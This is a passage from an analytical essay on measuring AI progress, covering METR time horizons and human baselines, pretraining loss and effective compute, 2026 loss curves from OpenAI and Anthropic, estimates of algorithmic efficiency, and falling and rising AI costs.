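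One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, argues that even errors related to task length would have little effect on the doubling time, because the tasks' lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks took half as long as recorded and the shortest were timed correctly, the range would lose one doubling and the doubling time would lengthen by about 8%. A tenfold error would lengthen it by a third. Claims of recent acceleration are less certain because most of the longer tasks had no human timings. The METR author acknowledges that a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration.

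### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues compared how quickly the maintainers of METR's own code and outside contractors solved real problems from it. The maintainers worked 5 to 18 times as fast. Three tasks that took a maintainer 5 minutes each took contractors between 69 and 93 minutes. A fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes.

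The AI models succeeded about as often as METR's curves predicted from the contractors' times, and much less often than the maintainers' times would suggest. One 5-minute job involved writing simple comments in ten files. Three models made about 30 attempts in total, and none fully succeeded.

Witkin treats the gap between contractor and maintainer times as proof that METR's human times are inflated, but whether they are depends on what they are used for. A model that has never seen a codebase is in much the same position as a new contractor, so contractor time is the fairer baseline for its general skill. A manager deciding whether to give the model a maintainer's work needs to know how long the maintainer would take. If contractors take ten times as long, a 5-hour horizon based on contractor time corresponds to about half an hour of a maintainer's work.

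In these few timings, the gap between contractors and maintainers was widest on the shortest tasks, which is the opposite of the pattern Witkin expects in the argument about the slope. One possible reason is that, in METR's recordings of tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Timing people who already know the setting would shorten the short tasks most, spread the task lengths further apart and make horizons appear to grow faster.

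### Estimated times on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues found a faster apparent trend on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Time horizons calculated from it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

The two sets of tasks used different human times. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR checked six of these estimates by having its own testers solve the problems.

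| Annotators' estimate | Length METR assigned | Average time of METR's testers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (four tasks) | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours (two tasks) | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes |

The testers took more than eight times as long as estimated on the easy problems but only 10% longer on the hard ones. Weaker models solve mostly easy problems, so the estimates shorten their horizons most. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew 6-fold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

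Kwa and colleagues suggest that the time estimates may explain the shorter doubling time, and a rough calculation shows that they could. The two assigned lengths are 4.9 doublings apart, but the testers' times are 2 doublings apart. If that held across the benchmark, using the testers' times would lengthen the doubling time from 70 days to about 173, longer than the 143 days on METR's own tasks. Six problems are too few to establish the true doubling time, but the difference between 70 and 143 days is weak evidence that models were improving faster on SWE-bench Verified.

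## Measuring progress by prediction loss and by compute

A human baseline changes with the people a researcher recruits, and most benchmarks stop distinguishing between models within a few years. Pretraining loss, a base model's average error in predicting text it hasn't seen, avoids both problems. A base model is a language model that developers have trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text but haven't yet taught to follow instructions, reason through problems or write working code.

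Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in the test text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then average the negative logarithms:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the loss L, is 0.77. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^L, or 2.15 here, so the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

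Loss doesn't show whether a model can complete a task, but lower loss usually accompanies better task performance. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) notes that models with a low training loss on high-quality text tend to do better on benchmarks.

### Converting loss into effective compute

A fall of 0.1 in loss means little to most people. Researchers can make it more concrete by asking how much extra computing power would have produced the same fall. The answer comes from a scaling law, a curve that they fit to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute:

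L = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the number of computing operations used in training. A and α are constants from the fit, and α sets how quickly extra compute reduces the loss. (C and α had different meanings in the ECI's formula.) E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. L − E is the reducible loss.

If α is 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79. A company that increased its compute tenfold every year would reduce this loss from 1.0 to 0.79, 0.63 and then 0.50. The yearly gains shrink from 0.21 to 0.13, even though compute grows at a constant rate. Steady exponential growth in compute should therefore produce a flattening loss curve, so the flattening isn't evidence that progress is running out.

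To convert a gain in loss into compute, write the law for an older result L₁ and a newer one L₂:

L₁ − E = A × C₁^(−α)

L₂ − E = A × C₂^(−α)

Dividing one equation by the other removes A and leaves (L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E) = (C₂ / C₁)^α. Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives

C₂ / C₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

This ratio, called the gain in effective compute, is how many times as much computing power the older training method would need to match the newer result. The table shows the gain that corresponds to a 0.1 fall in loss under different assumptions.

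| Reducible loss before the fall | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.2 times the compute | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 87 times | 9.3 times | 3.1 times |

Two analysts can place a model with a loss of 1.5 in different rows if they estimate E differently. If one estimates E at 0.5 and the other at 1.0, the first will calculate that the same improvement is equivalent to using 2.9 times the compute, and the second will calculate 9.3 times. Neither can observe E directly, so they have to extend a fitted curve far beyond the largest model anyone has trained, and curves with different values of E can fit the existing models about equally well.

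### OpenAI's loss curve bends in 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and wants AI companies to adopt perplexity as a shared metric for safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the published losses: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

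The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models, with the lines meeting in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. They excluded an unreleased internal OpenAI model from the fit.

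This acceleration survives a change of scale. The scaling law gives the growth rate of effective compute as

growth rate = (yearly fall in loss) / (α × (L − E))

When comparing two periods, α cancels out. The table uses round values for the loss, 0.9 before the break and 0.8 after it.

| Scale | Speed after the break, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | 7.1 times |
| Perplexity | 6.4 times |
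| Growth rate of effective compute, if E = 0 | 8.0 times |
| Growth rate of effective compute, if E = 0.5 | 9.5 times |

The amount of effective compute gained is far less certain. With α at 0.1, the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to 6 times the effective compute if E is 0, 17 times if E is 0.3, 95 times if E is 0.5 and about 750 times if E is 0.6. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, so it presumably thinks E is lower than that, but this doesn't rule out any of these values. The published losses are good evidence that OpenAI's models started to improve faster at predicting this code, but not that effective compute grew by any particular factor.

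### A slow baseline makes a large ratio

The "seven times as fast" figure also depends on how slow the earlier progress was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Much of the fall in loss before 2026 came from the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

When the earlier slope is close to zero, small changes to it greatly change the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. If loss falls by 0.156 a year after the break, an earlier rate of 0.039 a year implies a fourfold speed-up, while a rate of 0.016 implies about a tenfold one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's own range is about 4 to 10 times, depending on how it fits the trend.

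GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. An analyst who tracked only the lowest loss so far would therefore place part of the improvement a year earlier.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the break. It was widely understood, gw writes, that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model with the code name Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied a backlog of improvements and could then use computing power that had built up in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for larger training runs, which outsiders usually estimate at three to four months each.

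gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. That seems fair. Going from 0.99 to 0.76 in roughly four years is an average fall of about 0.06 a year. If the backlog explanation is right, OpenAI's lasting pace may be closer to this average than to either of METR's two slopes, because the earlier slope leaves out progress that OpenAI had made but not yet used, and the later one counts it all at once.

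The next few models should help show which explanation is right. If the 2026 models merely caught up on a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog runs out. If AI tools are making OpenAI's researchers permanently faster, the steep trend should continue. The internal model that METR left out of its fit improves further on GPT-6.2 Astra, but one more data point isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

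### Could the measurement have changed?

Loss is the total prediction error divided by the number of tokens, and companies sometimes change how their models split text into tokens. Suppose a model's errors on a file of code add up to 910 and the file contains 1,000 tokens, so the loss is 0.91. A new tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, might divide the same file into 950 longer tokens. A model that predicted the file equally well would then have a loss of 910 / 950, or 0.96. That increase of 0.05 would make the model look worse, canceling about two years of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026. Dividing the total error by the number of characters avoids the problem, because that number doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

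OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published series may not correct for this. If it doesn't, some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 could be an artifact of the switch, and the earlier trend was faster than it looks. But a switch in 2024 can't by itself explain a bend in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve could be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out data.

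The choice of test text could matter too. Raschka mentions deciding how much code to include in the training mix as one of the unglamorous sources of progress in pretraining. Training on a larger share of code would probably lower a model's loss on a codebase more than its loss on novels or legal documents. Publishing the same curve for several kinds of text would show how much of the 2026 break is specific to code.

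### Why capability indices show no matching break

Techkoll reports that a METR research note of December 5 found no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or METR's own index, the MCI. If better prediction makes models more capable, these capability measures should have bent upward then too.

The note's explanation is that benchmark performance depends only partly on the base model's loss. It also depends on how well the model uses additional output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a company can raise its scores by improving this skill while loss barely changes. METR thinks the balance between these two factors has shifted over time at OpenAI. It presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

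The hypothesis is most plausible if lower loss accounted for only a small part of earlier progress. Suppose an index was rising by 14 points a year, with 1 point coming from lower loss and 13 from better use of output tokens. If loss then falls seven times as fast, and an equal fall is always worth the same number of points, lower loss contributes 7 points a year. The index keeps its old pace only if the other contribution drops from 13 points to 7. If lower loss had contributed 2 points at the start, the other contribution would have to drop from 12 points to zero.

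Two OpenAI models suggest this was the case. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces the ones that succeed. Someone who looked only at loss would have concluded that OpenAI had made no progress. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* likewise dates the acceleration in OpenAI's ECI scores to 2024, when its models' loss was almost flat.

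Researchers could test METR's hypothesis by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should follow loss more closely and bend upward in early 2026.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer another way to separate the two sources. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the frontier gained 10 points in a year, models with no improvement in loss would still gain about 5. The result was similar whether Ivanov calculated perplexity on code, web text or other pretraining data.

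Ivanov acknowledges that the figure may not apply to the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies would also have more reason to improve other parts of training if a rule capped perplexity. But about half of the progress among the models the figure covers continued when loss was held constant, so loss can't stand in for capability in general.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its loss curve on December 4, 2026. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster during 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The difference somewhat supports gw's explanation, since a company without a long stall would have had a smaller backlog to release.

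The two companies' loss levels aren't comparable because they come from different datasets. A loss of 0.8 on one company's text could be harder to achieve than 0.7 on another's. The slopes are also hard to compare. If the irreducible loss E is 0.5 on one dataset and 0.2 on another, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes a third of the reducible loss on the first but only a sixth on the second.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the essay that accompanied the curve, responds to Pachocki's proposal that each company adopt limits based partly on loss and not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. At Anthropic, large-scale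 reinforcement learning greatly improved results on measures such as the ECI but left loss almost unchanged.

This matters more when a measure is used to limit pretraining than when it is plotted on a chart. Lorica describes Anthropic's worry that companies that had reached such a limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Anthropic also worries that they could use the wait to find better ways to train models, then move quickly once the limit was lifted. In both cases, the loss curve would be flat while the companies' ability to build stronger models increased.

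### Fixing the result or fixing the compute

A lower loss can come from a larger training run or from a better method. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = operations used × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets from each operation, compared with an older method. OpenAI's published chart has dates on its horizontal axis, so readers can't use it to separate efficiency gains from the effect of larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on that axis. Larger training runs would explain the improvement if the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, but if they lay below it, OpenAI's methods would have improved.

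Analysts commonly measure algorithmic progress either by fixing the result and measuring how much less compute a newer method needs to reach it, or by fixing the compute and measuring how much the result improves. The table applies both measures to a hypothetical method that needs a tenth of the compute for the same result, with α = 0.1.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss with the old method | 1.00 | 0.30 |
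| Reducible loss with the new method, same compute | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Gain at fixed compute | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Saving at a fixed result | 10 times | 10 times |

The method appears to help the strong model much less than the weak one if we compare their losses at fixed compute, but it helps both equally if we compare the compute they need to reach a fixed loss. Shrinking gains in loss from each year's new methods may therefore reflect a constant rate of progress in efficiency.

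The saving is only constant if the old and new methods share the same α. Suppose they perform equally well at 10¹⁵ operations and have the same E, but α is 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one. When the new method uses C operations, the old one needs

(C / 10¹⁵)^0.25 times as many

to match it. That is 10 times as many at 10¹⁹ operations and 100 times as many at 10²³. The measured gain grows tenfold just because training runs have grown, although nobody has invented anything in between. An estimate of algorithmic progress should therefore state the scale to which it applies.

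### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the standard historical estimate. Using more than 200 results on two collections of text, from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The 95% range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly improvements of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

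In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this progress to particular inventions. They took the total gain from 2012 to 2023 to be about 22,000-fold. But when they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Including others from the literature still left the total below 100-fold.

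Most of the gap depended on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a larger α than the LSTM networks it replaced, so its advantage grows with compute, as in the example above. By extrapolating to large training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain. Developers of small models had seen far slower progress than the usual figure suggests.

A much higher estimate, about 60-fold a year, is for "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the training compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. It comes from grouping models by their score on Artificial Analysis' index and tracking the least training compute that reached each score. The 60-fold figure is a weighted geometric mean across the groups, which range from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold. The median is 16-fold, so the choice of average changes the estimate almost fourfold.

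A critic argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, explained most of the result because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with much less. When the estimate's author removed both models, the mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew this claim but still considered the method unreliable because its estimates varied so widely. The author's overall estimate was also lower than the headline figure, at about 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

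Catch-up estimates also count more things as progress. A later developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, which the first developer to reach a given capability level couldn't do. Later models may also be better tuned to popular benchmarks. Reasoning models use much of their compute when they answer questions, so an estimate that counts only training compute understates the compute they use.

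In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. At that scale, better data had improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

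Patel and Han couldn't measure progress by loss because the training data varied. A model trained on encyclopedia-like text will be better at predicting an encyclopedia, even if it isn't more capable in general. The same problem affects OpenAI's curve if the company changed its training data between models. Patel and Han instead used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which made the results noisier.

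The data and model gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of roughly 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The table shows each estimate as a yearly factor.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Performance at predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Same level of loss | 2012–2023 | Less than 1.5 times |
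| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | Same level of loss | 2012–2023 | 2.2 times |
| Catch-up estimate | Score on a capability index | Recent models | 16 times (median) to about 60 times (mean) |
| Patel and Han | Average score on ten easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.9 times |

The low figures come from small training runs or from pretraining alone. The high figures include everything that helps a developer reproduce a known result, except compute the model uses after training. Each figure can be accurate for what it measures, so the spread doesn't show that progress accelerated from 2-fold to 60-fold a year.

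Patel and Han's split between data and models also depends on scale. Small models have little capacity, so data quality matters a great deal. A larger model may gain more from a bigger, less selective collection, because strict filtering leaves so little text that training has to repeat it dozens of times. Many improvements in model design help mainly by keeping very large training runs stable and affordable. An experiment at 10¹⁹ operations captures almost none of that benefit, so the model share would probably be higher at the frontier and the data share lower.

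The choice of estimate for efficiency growth can change how much AI progress appears to come from better methods rather than more compute. Suppose a company's training compute grows fourfold each year. If efficiency grows 1.9-fold, effective compute grows 7.6-fold, and better methods account for about a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows 2.8-fold, effective compute grows 11-fold, and better methods account for 43%.

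The catch-up figure of 60 can't validly be multiplied by the fourfold growth in compute, which would give a total of 240-fold and a share of 75%. The 60-fold figure describes how efficiently a developer can reach a level that someone else has already reached, while the fourfold growth describes a company trying to go beyond that level. Forecasts of how soon smaller developers will match today's best models should use a catch-up rate, but forecasting how fast the best models will improve needs an efficiency estimate from frontier-scale training, which neither small experiments nor catch-up data can provide directly.

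## Dividing by money

Developers count computing operations, but their customers pay in dollars, and the word "cost" can mean four different things:

- Price per token: what a provider charges for a fixed amount of text, usually a million tokens.
- Cost per attempt: the price per token times the number of tokens a model uses when it tries a task.
- Cost per solved task: total spending divided by the number of tasks solved, or cost per attempt ÷ success rate.
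- Cost of the best available result: what an attempt costs with the strongest model at its most thorough setting.

In this invented example, an ordinary model is also the best one in year 1. By year 2 a premium model is slightly better.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | Falls tenfold |
| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 2 million | Rises twentyfold |
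| Cost per attempt | $1 | $2 | Doubles |
| Success rate | 20% | 80% | Rises fourfold |
| Cost per solved task | $5 | $2.50 | Halves |
| Cost per attempt with the best model | $1 | $30 | Rises 30-fold |

Real prices and token counts can also move in opposite directions. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 needed about a fifth as many tokens as the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 to reach a similarly high score, but each token cost up to 1.7 times as much, so the cost per attempt fell by a factor of 3 to 5.

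gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) gives a similar case from Epoch AI's data. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting got the same score with 5 million. That is 8.6 times fewer tokens, but if each one cost three times as much, the bill would fall only 2.9-fold.

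### Failures and checking

Cost per solved task usually leaves out the cost of checking which attempts failed. Suppose it costs $20 to have a person check each attempt in the example above. The cost per solved task is then $105 in year 1 and $27.50 in year 2, so it falls almost fourfold instead of halving. Nearly all the saving comes from checking fewer failures.

For long tasks, the result also depends on how fast success rates fall as tasks get longer. The table assumes a model that costs $3 per hour of human work attempted and succeeds on half of 2-hour tasks. One column uses METR's curve with a slope of 0.6. The other assumes that the model's chance of success halves with every additional 2 hours of task length.

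| Task length | Cost per solved task, METR's curve | Cost per solved task, steady halving | Human at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $12 | $12 | $240 |
| 8 hours | $79 | $384 | $960 |
| 16 hours | $215 | $12,288 | $1,920 |

The two assumptions give the same relative cost at 2 hours, but at 16 hours the model costs about a ninth as much as a person under one and six times as much under the other.

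### The falling price of a fixed result

To measure how quickly AI gets cheaper, analysts usually hold performance constant. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, using prices up to February 2025:

1. Choose a performance level, set by the score of a model that was the best so far on that benchmark.
2. Go through the models in order of release, keeping each one that reaches the level at a lower price than all earlier models that reached it.
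3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time.

Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and performance level, with a median of 50-fold. When Epoch used only data from January 2024 onward, the median rose to 200-fold.

The series for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond shows what lies behind such a rate.

| Release | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Price per million tokens |
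|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Epoch's fitted line falls 40-fold a year. Comparing only the first and last prices gives about 27-fold a year. The price fell 46-fold in under 11 weeks in early 2024 and then barely moved for seven months, so neither rate describes a typical year. GPT-4's level was also easy to reach because it was only 8 points above chance.

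The 900-fold figure is more fragile. It is the yearly fall in the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on the same benchmark, extrapolated from four models released within seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12. The last of the four models was again Phi 4, which scored exactly 53%. If it had scored 52%, it would not have qualified, and the same method would give a fall of about 150-fold a year from the other three. Epoch reports a standard error of around 3 points for its own GPQA Diamond scores, so a one-point difference means very little.

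Epoch left out reasoning models because they use so many more tokens that comparing them by price per token would be misleading. It also checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark. Where the two measures differed most, the cost of the evaluation fell 200-fold per year and the price per token fell 400-fold, so the price per token was a fair substitute for the full cost for the models in the study.

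Measures of cost per task vary just as widely. An analysis of WeirdML and another coding benchmark, Aider Polyglot, found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by half roughly every two months, or 64-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the cost per correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics test MATH 500 but only 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024. There is no single rate at which AI gets cheaper, so a forecast that uses a rate should name the task and performance level it applies to.

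### The rising cost of the best result

*The Price of Progress* also argues that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was only possible with costlier models. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asks whether the same is true of METR's time horizons, and defines an "hourly" cost:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon / length of that horizon

The hours are human working hours, so the result can be compared with a wage. Ord took the costs from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows as its budget per task rises. A model's horizon grows faster than its budget at first, then more slowly, and finally levels off. The hourly cost is lowest at the point where the horizon stops growing faster than the budget.

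Those lowest costs ranged from $0.40 an hour for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for o3, against $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs were far higher on longer tasks. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on 2-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that METR's trend is partly the result of spending that can't keep growing.

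Ord lists several weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covers few models, and the analysis doesn't plot hourly cost against release date. METR seems to have estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, a particularly expensive model.

A later analysis of METR's data found a more basic problem with dividing a budget by a horizon, which is that the result can greatly overstate the cost of a typical task near the horizon. Suppose a model solves most 1-hour tasks for $1 each and some 4-hour tasks for $10 each. Raising the budget from $1 to $10 per task adds the 4-hour successes, which might raise the fitted 50% horizon to 1.6 hours. Ord's formula then gives $10 / 1.6, or $6.25 an hour, even though the 1-hour tasks still cost $1 each. In METR's data, GPT-5 solved tasks of 1 to 2 hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that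 range.

In the same analysis, current leading models' successful attempts at tasks near their horizons cost roughly 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend. This figure is probably somewhat too low, because models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failed attempts raised the cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed it little for most other models.

The later analysis is better evidence of what a company would pay for successful work. Ord's figures are closer to the cost of reaching METR's headline horizon, which includes rare successes on long tasks.

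#### Why both trends can be true

Ord's argument about the best models, even if right, is compatible with the falling prices Epoch reports. In this invented example, the cost of every task falls tenfold a year, and each year's best model can do tasks four times as long.

| | 1-hour task | 4-hour task | 16-hour task | Hourly cost of the longest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $10 | Not possible | Not possible | $10 |
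| Year 2 | $1 | $80 | Not possible | $20 |
| Year 3 | $0.10 | $8 | $640 | $40 |

Costs fall steeply within a single column, but each year the total cost of the longest possible task rises eightfold and its hourly cost doubles.

If these trends continued, the longest tasks models could do would first cost more than a $120-an-hour engineer in year 5, at $160 an hour. That price would take about six weeks to fall to $120. The next year's longest tasks would start at $320 an hour and take about five months to fall to $120. This delay would grow by 3.6 months each year, so the length of the longest task a model could do for less than a person would double every 7.8 months, while the length of the longest task it could do at any price would double every 6 months.

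### Putting a cap on spending

Capping spending directly tests whether rising budgets explain a trend. The later analysis of METR's data defines an affordable horizon as the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a set fraction of the human cost. From 2024 onward, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost.

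So the growth in horizons doesn't seem to have come from spending more relative to human wages. The tightest caps excluded some models, which leaves fewer points for the fit. METR also ran models with different supporting software, so their costs aren't strictly comparable, but those differences would have to change costs manyfold to alter the result much.

The type of cap also matters. A cap set at 1/32 of a $120-an-hour engineer's cost allows $3.75 for a 1-hour task and $60 for a 16-hour task. A flat cap of $5 per task would be looser for the 1-hour task but would allow only a twelfth as much for the 16-hour one. The flat cap would slow the trend more as horizons grew, because models would have to do longer jobs for the same money.

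Caps can also change the ranking of models. Ord notes that o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5 when all three had small token budgets, even though the newer models did better with large ones. A leaderboard that shows only each model's best score hides this reversal. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, o3's score also depended heavily on how much could be spent per task.

The apparent saving from switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 depends heavily on the length of the task. In METR's chart, GPT-4o's horizon levels off at around 10 minutes, whatever the budget. GPT-5 was slightly more expensive at that length, though the chart may overstate its cost. But GPT-5 could reach 2 hours, which GPT-4o could not do at any price, so the saving at that length was infinite.

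### Which tasks belong in the basket?

Statistical agencies have a similar problem when they measure inflation. They track the price of a fixed basket of goods, but people's purchases change, and new products have no price in earlier years. For AI, a basket of old tasks shows how much cheaper those tasks have become, but users may now be buying very different ones.

Suppose a company pays $0.10 each for 1,000 AI-drafted emails in year 1. In year 2, an email costs $0.002, and the company also pays $5 each for 60 programming jobs that no model could do before.

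| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 emails | $100 | $2 |
| 60 programming jobs | No price | $300 |
| Total bill | $100 | $302 |

The old basket became 50 times cheaper, but that saving applies to only $2 of the company's $302 bill. The new basket can't be priced in year 1, but an analyst could fill the gap with what a person would have charged, say $100 per job. The new basket would then have cost $6,100 in year 1, so its price would have fallen about 20-fold. This probably overstates the fall, because a company that didn't hire anyone at $100 presumably valued the work at less than that.

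Another approach is to track the prices of the models people buy at each point in time. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by market tier and finds that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Those are yearly falls of 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold, compared with Epoch's median of 50-fold. The gap is large mainly because the models in each tier keep improving. A customer who always buys a mid-tier model gets a modest price cut and a much better product, while Epoch's method counts the whole improvement as a price cut.

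Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026) uses spending data from the company Ramp to show that businesses' average price per million tokens fell fourfold in a year. This average reflects both price cuts and changes in what businesses buy. If a company that uses only a $10 model moves half of its tokens to a $1 model, its average price drops to $5.50 even though no provider has changed a price.

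A company forecasting next year's bill should therefore start from the prices and token counts of the tasks it expects to run. The fixed-performance rate is more useful for estimating when a task that is now too expensive will become affordable.

### List prices, provider costs and wages

All of these trends use the prices customers pay, which may differ from a provider's cost of running a model. Suppose a provider's cost per million tokens falls from $4 to $2 while its price falls from $8 to $1. The price has dropped eightfold, but only a factor of 2 comes from better technology. The other factor of 4 comes from going from a profit to a loss, which the provider can't repeat every year. Epoch says shrinking profit margins may explain some of the price falls it measured, but it found no clear evidence of this.

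Prices of open-weight models offer a partial check, because many companies can host the same model and competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. One analysis of the cheapest models at each MMLU score level found that prices fell much more slowly, and more evenly across levels, among openly licensed models than among all models. This suggests that competition and pricing strategy contributed to the fastest declines.

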